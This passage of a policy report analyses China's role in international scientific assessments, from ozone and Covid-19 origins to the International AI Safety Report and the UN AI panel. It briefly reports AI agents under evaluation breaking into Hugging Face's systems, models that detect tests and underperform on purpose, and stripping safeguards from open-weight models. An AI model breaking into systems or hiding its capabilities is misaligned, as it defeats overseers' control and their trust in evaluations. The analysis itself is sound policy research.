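The Chinese and international members agreed on these ratings together. IPCC authors also use judgement when they choose a confidence term, but they work from published studies that anyone can check. Here the Chinese members, who made up half the team, worked under a government that the answer might embarrass, and the international members depended on them for the evidence. Ben Embarek later told Danish television that his Chinese counterparts at first did not want the report to mention a laboratory accident. He said they agreed to its inclusion on condition that the report recommended no specific studies of that possibility.

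Readers could not tell how much of the word "extremely" came from evidence and how much from negotiation, which defeats the purpose of an assessment. The rating may still have been correct. The international members may well have thought a laboratory accident improbable, and several said so afterwards.

### Raw data

The main dispute was over what data the Chinese side had provided. The joint study identified 174 cases from December 2019. Dominic Dwyer, an Australian member of the team, said that the international experts had asked for each patient's anonymised records but received a summary. With individual records, they could have checked who had been to the Huanan market, where many of the early patients worked or shopped, and how doctors had decided what counted as a case, rather than relying on the choices of the people who compiled the summary.

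To look for earlier infections, Chinese researchers reviewed about 76,000 records of patients with respiratory illness in October and November 2019. They picked out 92 patients whose symptoms might have been Covid-19, then ruled out all of them. If the first filter was too strict, it would have missed real cases, and the outsiders could not rerun the search with a looser one.

Liang replied that both halves of the team had seen the same material, and that Chinese law prevented the foreigners from copying some of it or taking it away. Privacy law is a real constraint, and hospitals in many countries would hesitate to give patients' records to foreigners. But privacy is a weaker reason for restricting anonymised records, and it doesn't apply to information about animals or laboratories.

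On the day the report appeared, WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said the team had told him it had difficulty getting raw data. He also said that the team's assessment of a laboratory accident had not been extensive enough and that all hypotheses remained open. Fourteen governments, including the United States, Britain and Japan, complained in a statement of delay and a lack of access to complete, original data and samples.

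In July 2021 Tedros proposed a second phase that would include audits of laboratories in Wuhan. Zeng Yixin, a deputy head of China's National Health Commission, rejected the plan within a week and said it showed arrogance towards science. China has since argued that it has done its part and that investigators should look in other countries. A Chinese government white paper of April 2025 suggested that the virus might have originated in the United States.

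### WHO's later advisory group

In late 2021, WHO set up the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens. It recruited the members, including a Chinese scientist, through an open call instead of negotiating half of the places with Beijing. This solved the problem of who would write the conclusions but did not improve access, since the group could only ask for information.

The group's assessment, published in June 2025, found that the weight of the available evidence pointed to the virus having spread from animals to people, either directly from bats or through another species. The group could not properly investigate the possibility of a laboratory accident, and it could not rule one out. WHO said that China had not supplied hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, detailed information on animals sold in Wuhan's markets, or information on the work and safety conditions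 at the city's laboratories. The group also could not examine the intelligence that some other governments cited for their own conclusions. One of its 27 members resigned shortly before publication, and three asked for their names to be left off.

Both reports lean towards an animal origin, so the newer one does not vindicate those who thought the first was a cover-up. They differ in how they treat the missing information. The joint study called a laboratory accident extremely unlikely after a visit of a few hours to the institute concerned. Four years later, an independent group with more published research to draw on said it could not tell whether one had happened.

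### Why the outcomes differed

The clearest difference is that China could not keep CFC-11 inside its borders. The gas drifted over Korea and Japan, where scientists could measure it without permission, much as outsiders can test a Chinese AI model once its developer has released it. Beijing also knew that they would keep measuring. Within a year or two, their measurements would have exposed a false claim that the factories had closed.

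Most of the evidence on the virus was in Chinese hospitals and laboratories, but outsiders obtained some of it. In 2021 the American biologist Jesse Bloom recovered early virus sequences that Chinese researchers had asked an American database to delete. In 2023 the French scientist Florence Débarre noticed that Chinese researchers had uploaded genetic data from the Huanan market to an international database. She and her colleagues found that some samples containing the virus also contained DNA from raccoon dogs, which can catch it. Access to the data was cut off soon after they contacted the researchers who had collected it. Both discoveries relied on samples that Chinese scientists had taken, and outsiders could study the data only because it had been uploaded to servers outside China.

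It also mattered who would be blamed. Small foam makers and their suppliers had broken Chinese law as well as the treaty, so the government could punish them and present itself as the enforcer. A laboratory accident would have implicated a state institute. Even an origin in the wildlife trade would have raised questions about the officials who licensed the markets and those who were slow to warn the public in January 2020. The missing data on market animals suggest that Beijing wanted to protect more than the laboratory, since otherwise it would have had good reason to release evidence for an animal source.

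The investigations also took place in very different institutions. Chinese officials and scientists had worked with the ozone panels for decades, and China expected further grants from the Multilateral Fund. They also knew that the affair would end if the factories stopped. WHO assembled its team to answer one politically charged question, while President Trump was blaming China for the pandemic and withdrawing the United States from the organisation. China could do nothing to undo the pandemic. Finding the source might help prevent another one, which would benefit everyone, but the blame, and perhaps demands for compensation, would fall on China.

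All of these differences favoured cooperation on CFC-11 and discouraged it on the virus, so the two cases can't show which difference mattered most or whether any of them would have been enough alone.

The HFC-23 case suggests that outside evidence and a trusted institution don't reliably produce a quick correction. As with CFC-11, scientists can measure the gas without China's consent, the same panels report on it, and the same fund exists to pay for remedies, yet the gap has stayed open for about ten years. One possible reason is that HFC-23 comes from plants making a legal product and the accuracy of official reports is partly in question, so the fault lies closer to the state than it did with hidden CFC-11 workshops. Another is that China's obligations are newer, since it accepted the Kigali Amendment only in 2021. A fall in emissions in the next few years would weaken the comparison.

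The two cases suggest that when outsiders can gather the evidence themselves, China's government can contest a finding but can't prevent it, and has some reason to correct the problem before the next measurement. When China controls the evidence, investigators may get access only if Chinese scientists join the team, and including them gives the government influence over the result. Neither case offers evidence that the scientists' participation made their government more forthcoming.

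Even this claim rests on a skewed sample, because the sample excludes violations that no foreign instrument can detect. Montzka said of the CFC-11 investigation, "I think we got lucky this time", because the stations happened to be downwind of the factories. Nobody can say how often China, or any other country, corrects a problem that only its own officials know about.

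## Chinese scientists and the Chinese government in AI assessment bodies

Two international bodies now assess artificial intelligence for governments. Chinese experts serve on both, and the Chinese government has nominated an adviser to one and voted for the other. The government has much less say over the wording of their reports than it has at the IPCC.

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, Britain, in November 2023. It covers general-purpose AI, which can perform many kinds of tasks. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the 2018 Turing Award, chairs it. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

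According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), a team of 33 writers drafted the second edition from existing research, and outside specialists read the early drafts. A combined draft then went to senior academics, companies, civil society groups and an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by governments and international organisations. The writers considered the comments and used those they thought appropriate. They had full discretion over the content, and Bengio has ultimate responsibility for it.

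The Expert Advisory Panel gave "technical feedback only", so a government's nominee can tell the writers that a claim is wrong or poorly supported but cannot stop them from publishing it. Taking part commits governments to little, since the report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent their views. Britain's science ministry, DSIT, put a similar disclaimer on the interim version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024).

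Panel members' one duty besides commenting is to "share and promote the findings of the report in their own countries", according to the membership notice for the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*. This could bring the findings to Chinese officials, but that depends on the nominee's efforts, and the Chinese government does not have to respond.

The second edition no longer covers bias, privacy, copyright or environmental damage. It concentrates on dangers from the most capable systems, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. Bengio and colleagues wanted it to complement the UN panel's work, which covers AI's benefits as well as its risks.

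### Chinese contributors to the 2026 edition

| Role | What the role allows | From Chinese institutions | Total in the role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair, lead writers, chapter leads and core writers | Writing and settling the text | None | 10 |
| Writing group | Writing | Kwan Yee Ng | 24 |
| Senior advisers | Comments | Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang | 24 |
| Expert Advisory Panel | Technical feedback | The government's nominee | 29 countries and 3 organisations |
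| Industry reviewers | Comments | None | 18 companies |

In July 2025, while the second edition was being prepared, China's nominee was Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation. Some governments instead chose serving officials, such as France's national coordinator for AI. Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Zhang, a former president of the search company Baidu, are at Tsinghua University. Ng works for Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing.

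Ng is the only one of the 33 writers whose listed employer is Chinese. That is 3%, about the same as China's share of IPCC authors in 1990, while at least ten of the writers work at American universities or think tanks. One more writer would double China's share, and the count excludes any Chinese citizens who work abroad. Still, the Chinese participants mostly comment on the text and seldom write it. This is a weak basis for an expert community of the kind Haas described, though a small group can still have influence. On ozone, one chemist with access to one senior official seems to have been enough to get the Chinese government's attention.

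More surprisingly, none of the 18 companies that reviewed the draft is Chinese. They include most of the leading American developers, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, as well as South Korea's LG and Naver and the Emirati firm G42. Alibaba and DeepSeek, two of the best-known Chinese developers, may have declined to take part, or the organisers may not have asked them.

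The US government is missing too. In July 2025 its nominee was Abby Warren, a lawyer at the Department of Commerce. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues name the same countries and organisations as the July list, except the United States, and don't explain its absence. The Chinese government therefore has a seat and the US government does not, although Americans did much to write the report and Chinese institutions contributed one writer. China's seat shows that it is willing to be involved, but it requires almost nothing of the government.

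### How the UN chose its panel

The UN body is the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence. An advisory group to the UN Secretary-General proposed it in 2024, and member states agreed to it that September in the Global Digital Compact, a set of digital policies. The UN General Assembly adopted the panel's founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, on 26 August 2025.

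Under the resolution, the panel has 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They must produce one summary report a year, which should be relevant to policy but should not recommend policies, and they may add shorter "thematic briefs". Their work is limited to non-military AI, so it excludes the military uses over which the United States and China probably distrust each other most.

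Anyone could apply to join the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. According to its *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries did. Two UN agencies and the UN's digital office reviewed the candidates, the Secretary-General recommended 40, and the General Assembly appointed them. The resolution called for the Secretary-General to give "due consideration" to nominations from governments, so states could propose people but not require their appointment. Ukraine objected to Andrei Neznamov, a Russian member it described as Moscow's nominee. Beijing may well have nominated the panel's two Chinese members, but this is a guess.

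Both Chinese members have worked closely on building and applying AI. Wang Jian founded Alibaba Cloud, belongs to the Chinese Academy of Engineering and has run the research institute Zhejiang Lab since July 2023. Song Haitao is a dean at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute. Their biographies in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* credit Song with linking technical work to "high-level policy-making" and industry, and mention no research on AI risk by either man.

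No country may have more than two members on the panel, and only China, Germany and the United States have two. But the limit applies to nationality, and at least five members of other nationalities work at American universities or companies. Chinese institutions therefore have less weight than China's maximum number of seats would suggest.

Members serve in a personal capacity, which is supposed to limit government influence, and each has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government. Outsiders can't easily check whether members keep this promise, and it is hard to keep for those whose employers depend on the state. Candidates also had to disclose conflicts of interest, but the resolution doesn't require anyone to publish the disclosures. Wang's past work at Alibaba is one reason an outsider might want to see them, though members currently employed by Microsoft, Google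 DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce have more direct conflicts.

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel has not explained how it understands, secures or demonstrates its independence. Without that explanation, they argue, the panel is hard to distinguish from the interest groups already trying to shape AI policy. Britain had raised a related concern when the General Assembly appointed the panel's members, urging them to agree on and publish rules for using evidence and handling disagreement.

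### How China and the United States voted

The United States let the General Assembly create the panel without a vote. But when the Assembly met on 12 February 2026 to appoint the members, the American delegate asked for a recorded vote. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The remaining 72 member states did not vote.

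The American delegation called the panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and said the United States would not hand authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence (AP, 2026). The panel has no authority to set rules, but it could affect which rules other governments consider.

China voted in favour. Its delegate asked the panel to treat capacity-building, the UN's term for helping poorer countries acquire skills, equipment and institutions, as a "core issue". The delegate also wanted the panel's work to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development. These requests resemble China's demands over ozone in 1989, except that China is now one of the two leading producers of AI and would be asked to share it.

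The vote is weak evidence of cooperation, because it committed China to nothing and 116 other countries voted the same way. It did bring China some credit, because the United States was opposed and China became the more supportive of the two leading AI powers. The same had happened on climate after the United States turned against the Paris Agreement. China has not publicly given the panel money. The panel thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private foundation, as its donors.

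The UN's wider role in AI has less support than the February vote suggests. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that a General Assembly committee approved a separate draft on AI governance in November 2026 by only 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, after the United States and the European Union objected. The draft did not concern the panel, but the Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms in 2027, when it reviews the Global Digital Compact.

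### The preliminary report and the first brief

The members met for the first time on 3 March 2026 and elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, as co-chairs. Bengio now leads both AI assessments. At least two other members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are senior advisers to the International AI Safety Report. No Chinese expert is known to serve on both. Because some of the same people work on both assessments, agreement between them is weaker confirmation of a conclusion than agreement between separate groups would be.

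The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report on 1 July, after a three-day in-person meeting and more than 60 online meetings. Wang and Song put their names to the report, which warns that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems do not yet exist, and that the concentration of AI in a few firms and countries could enable "authoritarian capture". The report represents a "broad consensus" and no member has to endorse every point, so either man may disagree with particular statements in it. It also does not commit their government to any of those statements.

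The preliminary report discusses at length the subject China had raised in February. It describes an "AI divide" between countries that can shape the technology and those that can only use it, and notes that 118 countries, mostly in the global south, take no part in the main discussions of AI governance. China deserves little credit for this coverage, since many of the members come from developing countries and would have wanted the subject covered anyway.

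The first thematic brief followed on 21 September and dealt with an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), says three conditions for losing control had occurred together in a real system: the agents had a goal their developers did not intend, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed them to. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not treat the uncertainty as reassuring.

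The IPCC could not have published a report within months of the event it described. But the brief is about an American company, so it doesn't show how the panel would handle an incident at a Chinese one. Members would need enough published evidence, and Wang and Song would be in an awkward position, as would colleagues with funding or partners in China. The next annual report is due for a UN meeting in New York in May 2027. If it compares companies' safety practices by country, it might give some indication of how the panel would handle such an incident.

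### Comparison with the IPCC and the ozone panels

| | IPCC | Ozone science panel | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part governments play in choosing experts | Nominate most authors | Appoint co-chairs and may suggest authors | Nominate advisers who comment on drafts | May nominate candidates; the General Assembly appoints the members |
| Who writes | Selected authors | Authors recruited by the co-chairs and steering committee | The chair's writing team | The 40 members, with drafting support |
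| Government control of the text | Line-by-line approval of the summary | No scheduled stage for delegations | Technical feedback that writers may reject | None |
| Time between main reports | Six to seven years | Four years | About one year | One year |

Both AI bodies are much closer to the ozone panels than to the IPCC in who controls the text. The UN states that its AI panel's findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". Chinese delegates therefore cannot contest the wording of an AI report in an approval session, as they did with IPCC reports in Brussels and Interlaken.

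The ozone panels, however, report to the parties to a treaty, who can then commit themselves to limits and payments. The UN's AI panel reports to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments, companies and civil society that lasts up to two days. In 2027 the Dialogue's co-chairs are to consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities. This is the closest the present arrangements come to a commitment, but it falls far short of a treaty, and China could accept all of the panel's findings without taking on any obligation.

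### Should governments approve the text?

Some people who call for an "IPCC for AI" want only a standing body of respected scientists, without the IPCC's approval procedure. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, which came out while governments were negotiating the panel, borrowed parts of the IPCC's structure. The Secretary-General would draw up a list of experts from open nominations, and an Advisory Council would approve it. A central Expert Committee would oversee working groups, each with at most three members with industry ties. Companies and civil society would have their own advisory councils.

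The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) proposed a process that differed from the IPCC's mainly in being faster. Each working group would publish a report and update it six months later. A group could release a draft as soon as its own members approved it, and the Expert Committee would use the results for an annual report. The UN resolution lets the panel set up working groups but leaves the design to its members.

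Governments disagreed over how independent the panel should be. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, describes the negotiations in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The bloc wanted governments to provide limited guidance on the panel's administration and have more say in nominating experts. Rich countries firmly opposed any channel for government influence. China usually works with the bloc at the UN, but Oweke doesn't say what China wanted. Governments couldn't agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague resolution. At the IPCC, by contrast, member governments decide the rules of procedure.

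Oweke sees a trade-off between credibility and relevance. Too much government involvement damages an assessment's scientific standing, but scientists who work in complete isolation from governments may produce findings that nobody uses. Supporters of government approval can point out that China later used IPCC figures its delegates had approved, including one they had resisted.

Government approval may also be useful because a government preparing for an approval session has to get its ministries to read the drafts, as China's does for the IPCC. No Chinese ministry has to read drafts from the UN's AI panel, which is a real loss if assessments influence governments partly by making officials study them. A formal government review could provide much of that benefit without giving anyone a veto.

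The usual argument against approval is that it takes too long. The panel cites a study finding that the length of certain software tasks AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. Even at the slower rate, a six-year IPCC cycle would span about ten doublings, so its evidence would be useless by the end. But an approval session lasts only about a week, and the IPCC spends most of its time writing and reviewing very long reports. Governments could in principle approve a short AI summary every year if they accepted a fixed timetable, which the IPCC's members have failed to do.

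Independence is the stronger argument. Under a consensus rule, the United States and China could each block a sentence, and both would have reason to. China might object to the phrase "authoritarian capture", and the United States to criticism of a market that American firms dominate. Delegations would probably keep general statements about risk and remove anything that identified a country or company, just as IPCC delegations have removed comparisons between countries.

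The commitment that governments would get in exchange looks small. The United States voted against the panel and would probably not attend an approval session. China might then approve a text that did not bind its main competitor, which would give it a reason to demand weaker wording. For now, leaving the text to the scientists seems better, though the choice would be less clear if the two governments began negotiating limits on AI and needed an agreed set of facts.

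### Evidence that companies hold

Even if governments take no part in drafting an AI assessment, its writers still lack access to most of the evidence. IPCC authors can draw on temperature records and satellite data from public institutions in many countries, whereas most of the information about an advanced AI model belongs to the company that made it. Private firms developed 91% of the notable models of 2025, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which counts 59 notable models from the United States, 35 from China and 13 from everywhere else.

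AI developers know what data they used, which tests they ran and which results worried them. Governments' own experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share, and developers design most of the tests. The panel concludes that any assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill, unlike in medicine or aviation, where outside assessors apply common standards.

Openness would solve only part of this, because the tests have become less reliable. A model's training data may have included the answers. The best models all score close to full marks on many older tests. Some models can tell when they are being tested, and could hide a dangerous ability by performing badly on purpose. Researchers are developing ways to look inside a model for signs of deception, but they need access to its internal workings, which companies with closed models seldom allow.

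Neither AI body can demand records. Under the UN resolution, the panel must synthesise existing research, so it depends on what others have published. The team that studied the origins of Covid-19 faced a similar problem with the Chinese government, but in AI the problem starts with companies, in both China and the United States. American firms at least comment on drafts of the International AI Safety Report. They can correct mistakes about their systems that the writers would otherwise miss, but they also have an interest in what the report says.

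Chinese participants can direct colleagues to research published only in Chinese, and they may know whom to ask at a Chinese company. This help is modest, but it could matter a good deal because the panel finds that both the evidence on AI's effects and the means of testing models are concentrated in a few places and languages. Wang presumably knows Alibaba well, but he can't reveal its confidential results, just as the member who works at Google DeepMind can't reveal Google's.

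### What outsiders can learn from open Chinese models

Alibaba, DeepSeek and other Chinese companies have published the weights of many of their models. Weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how a model responds. Anyone with enough computing power can download them and run the model without asking the company or the Chinese government. Outsiders can therefore examine these models more thoroughly than closed American models, which they can usually reach only through the developer's service.

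The panel distinguishes such "open-weight" models from "open-source" ones, whose developers also release some of what went into making them, such as training data. The difference determines what a foreign laboratory can find out:

| Question | Can outsiders answer it from the weights? |
|---|---|
| Can the model help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon? | Largely, by testing it, unless it hides what it can do |
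| How easily can someone remove its safeguards? | Yes, by retraining a copy |
| Do its internal workings show signs of deception? | Partly, since the methods are immature |
| What data did the company train it on? | No |
| What did the company's own safety tests find? | No |
| How are people using it? | No, and the company can't see what happens to downloaded copies either |
| What can the company's unreleased models do? | No |

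The last question may be the most important for an assessment meant to give early warning. Companies can use a model internally before releasing it, and some may never release their most capable ones. Tests of published weights then cover only the previous generation. They also can't show how the company decided a model was safe enough to release, which a government would need to know for assurance about the next one.

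Foreign researchers can repeat the tests on published Chinese models without Beijing's permission, just as they could measure CFC-11. But the gas drifted across the border on its own, while access to the models depends on the companies continuing to publish them. If the companies stopped, by choice or on government orders, foreign researchers would have only the versions they already had.

An open model is also harder to correct than a factory that makes a banned gas. Once a company has published a model's weights, it can do almost nothing to prevent misuse, because others can strip out the safeguards and the company can't recall the copies. If a test finds a dangerous ability in a published Chinese model, the developer or the government may handle the next release differently, but it is too late to contain the model already published.

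## Evidence that AI assessments have influenced Chinese policy

Nobody seems to have found a Chinese policy document that cites the International AI Safety Report or the UN panel. Chinese officials were writing about keeping AI under human control almost three years before the first international assessment appeared. There is better evidence that Chinese scientists raised the subject themselves, through papers, private meetings with foreign colleagues and seats on government committees.

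### "Human control" in Chinese documents

Chinese government documents mentioned the danger of losing control of AI before the assessments came out, so the assessments probably did not introduce the government to the idea. Most of the early dates below come from *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan 2024), an article for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank.

| Date | In China | International assessments |
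|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | A science ministry committee asks that AI be "always under human control" | None |
| October 2023 | Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative uses almost the same words | None |
| May 2024 | | Interim International AI Safety Report |
| July 2024 | The Communist Party leadership calls for oversight of AI safety | |
| September 2024 | AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0 | |
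| January 2025 | Draft plan for AI safety standards | First full International AI Safety Report |
| September 2025 | AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | |
| February 2026 | | Second International AI Safety Report |
| July 2026 | | UN panel's preliminary report |

Xi launched his initiative a few weeks before governments met at Bletchley Park and commissioned the International AI Safety Report. In November 2026 he told President Trump that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). His wording has barely changed since 2023, although the assessments published since then describe in some detail how control might fail.

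It is also unclear what Chinese officials mean by control. For years they called for "controllable" AI, and Sheehan thinks the context pointed to state control over the technology, not to whether a system would obey its operators. The Chinese word *anquan* is also ambiguous, meaning both "safety" and "security". Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of "loss of control" for AI in Chinese writing. If officials had taken the idea from an assessment, they would probably have taken a definition from it too.

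### The AI Safety Governance Framework

The closest parallels to the assessments are in the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, a standards committee under China's internet regulator, published it in 2024 and revised it a year later. The framework isn't binding, but it leads to rules. Within four months of the first version, the committee drafted a plan for the standards needed to carry it out. Some of these standards, on labelling AI-generated content, have since taken effect.

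Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, compare the two versions. The second has much more on several dangers:

- Terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.
- People could lose control of advanced systems. A new list of principles puts this subject first.
- Criminals could retrain models whose weights are public, and flaws in those models could spread to products built on them.
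- Demand for human labour could fall sharply.

The International AI Safety Report had covered much the same topics eight months earlier, so the drafters may have used it. But by 2025 these topics were common in AI research and in companies' safety documents. Sheehan and Singer link the changes to the spread of open models and the arrival of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Chinese companies had released many of the open models, which gave the regulator its own reason to worry about them.

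The drafters' remedies are also a poor match for the assessments' concerns. The drafters propose "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations, and want people to keep the final decision at critical stages. These measures would help with a system that malfunctions visibly, but would do much less about a model that recognises a safety test and hides its capabilities, which both assessments treat as a serious problem.

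TC260 acknowledged that its *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) was meant to implement Xi's initiative. The acknowledgements in version 2.0 list Chinese research laboratories, universities and companies, including Alibaba and Huawei. Sheehan and Singer mention no international assessment as a source, but they were not looking for citations, and only a search of the full Chinese texts could show whether either version cites one.

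Other Chinese publications refer to foreign work in general terms. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, wrote in the preface to its December 2024 report on AI risk that the report drew widely on international action and other economies' efforts. The preface mentions Xi's initiative but does not mention any assessment. An expert quoted in China Daily said that Framework 2.0 responded to "consensus concepts such as trustworthy AI and AI for good", which are much vaguer than anything in the assessments.

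Missing citations are weak evidence that the assessments had no influence, however. The Chinese government's 2008 climate white paper used IPCC figures without naming the IPCC. Readers could trace those figures to their source, but a category such as "loss of control" could have come from many places.

The AI assessments are also recent. The interim International AI Safety Report is two and a half years old, and the UN panel's first report came out about ten months after Framework 2.0. China's national climate programme, which cited the IPCC by name, appeared 17 years after the IPCC's first assessment. So the absence of citations can't show that the AI assessments have had no influence. It suggests that Chinese officials don't yet see them as an authority worth citing in public, the way they now see the IPCC.

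Chinese academics have read the international AI assessments. *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report* (Liu and Yuan, 2026) summarised the second edition of that report for a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai. The centre's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (Fudan CGAIG, 2026) praised the UN panel, especially for its attention to developing countries and its recognition of Chinese open models. The Chinese government often makes both points itself. Such commentary might reach officials, but there is no sign yet that it has changed what they do.

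### Andrew Yao and other scientists

Sheehan's 2024 article is the best-known argument that scientists changed official thinking. He gives particular weight to Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University. Yao spent thirty years at American universities before returning to China in 2004, and his former students have founded leading AI companies.

In 2021, before Yao spoke up, Wen Gao, who runs a large AI laboratory, co-wrote a paper on machines that could improve themselves until they far surpassed people. He and his colleagues wrote that without enough countermeasures, the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". Gao advises the government and as of 2024 was the only scientist to have led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body. Sheehan doesn't say whether the session dealt with catastrophic risk.

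Yao had mentioned safety in talks since about 2020, but he spoke of it more urgently after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. In October 2023 he joined Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others in a paper warning that unchecked AI could lead to "large-scale loss of life". Another co-author was Xue Lan, a scholar of technology policy who chaired the committee behind the science ministry's 2021 text. Xi announced his initiative the month the paper appeared.

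In July 2024, the Party's leaders called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence" in the decision of their Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for about five years. The passage comes after food and drug safety and the control of biological hazards, while a separate section covers AI-generated content. This placement is the best evidence that leaders had begun to think of AI as a possible cause of large accidents. Later Party commentary was mixed. An official explainer discussed jobs, privacy and international relations, whereas an article in the *People's Daily* called for research into "frontier safety technology".

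Sheehan argues that academics have more say in Chinese policy than in American policy, because they fill government advisory committees and because Chinese business leaders are less willing or able to shape public debate. That makes the scientists' influence plausible. But he doesn't identify a letter or briefing in which Yao persuaded a leader, and ChatGPT could have alarmed the scientists and the officials independently.

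Xue's role is better documented. As the committee's chairman, he contributed to an official text calling for human control, and Xi's initiative repeated the phrase two years later. Similarly, in the ozone case, Tang Xiaoyan led the drafting of China's national plan. Both were able to influence the wording of government documents without an international assessment.

In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a conversation recorded around the May 2026 summit in Beijing, Sheehan recalls asking people involved in Framework 2.0 about its new safety passages. They told him that the subject was on the agenda but that they didn't yet know what they thought about it. The admission is credible because a foreign researcher would probably have welcomed a stronger claim. It suggests that scientists' concerns had reached policymakers by 2025 but had not yet changed their view of China's interests.

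### Private dialogues and the assessments

Several of these scientists work with foreigners in more than one setting. Yao, an adviser to the International AI Safety Report, has also signed joint statements at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which are private meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. According to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of statements compiled by MIRI, an American group that campaigns on AI risk, Yao helps to lead the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), along with Xue and Yi Zeng, China's nominee to the Safety Report's advisory panel. CnAISDA is described there as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and the United States.

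If one of them persuades an official, it will be very hard to tell which setting the argument came from. The dates help a little, because Yao and Bengio published their joint warning before governments had commissioned the report that Bengio chairs, so their cooperation can't have begun there. CnAISDA's origins also predate the report. Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces them to a small group of Chinese scientists who became concerned in the late 2010s, and to years of effort by Yao, Xue and Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs.

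The private dialogues may have had one practical effect, on the Chinese AI company Zhipu. In March 2024 scientists and company representatives met in Beijing and agreed on "red lines" that AI developers should not cross. Zhipu's head, Peng Zhang, was among those who signed. Two months later, at a summit in Seoul, Zhipu became the first Chinese company to join an international set of safety commitments. The interim International AI Safety Report came out at the same summit, too late to have had much influence on that decision. Zhipu may also have had commercial reasons for wanting to appear alongside the leading foreign developers.

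Yao and Zeng might still have learned something useful from the assessments, such as which findings experts had disputed. But there is no public record of any advice they gave in Beijing as a result.

The closest thing to testimony about the assessments' effect comes from a July 2026 meeting of AI policy specialists. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that participants saw views of AI risk converging across international forums, partly because of the two assessments. They don't name the speakers or say whether any participants came from China.

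### Domestic control and diplomatic standing

The Chinese government's first AI rules dealt with recommendation algorithms and fake videos. The safety reviews they required were designed mainly to stop politically sensitive content and protect citizens' economic and social rights, and Sheehan and Singer expect content to remain the priority. A sceptic would say that the government talks about AI safety to strengthen its control at home. But Sheehan and Singer also point out that an AI system beyond human control would be beyond the Party's control, so even a government concerned only with its own power would have reason to fear it.

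*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) finds that Chinese AI policy has swung between control and growth since 2017 as China's view of its technological and economic position has changed. If so, leaders' interest in safety may rise when they think China is catching up and fade when they think it is falling behind, regardless of what any assessment concludes.

Another motive is international standing. Chinese officials have often worried about being shut out of international rule-making, and signing the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 kept them involved without any new obligations. An interviewee told the China Media Project that the leadership had come to see AI governance as a matter of national power and geopolitical position. China is also building a World AI Cooperation Organization, to be based in Shanghai. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries signed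 its founding agreement in July 2026, the same month the UN panel published its first report. China would have had less need for its own organisation if it were mainly interested in learning from the panel.

Yet the framework doesn't appear to have been written for a foreign audience. TC260 released version 2.0 during China's annual cybersecurity week, a domestic event. At the UN General Assembly the following week, China presented a plan for spreading the use of AI. A government seeking credit for its work on safety would probably have presented the framework there instead.

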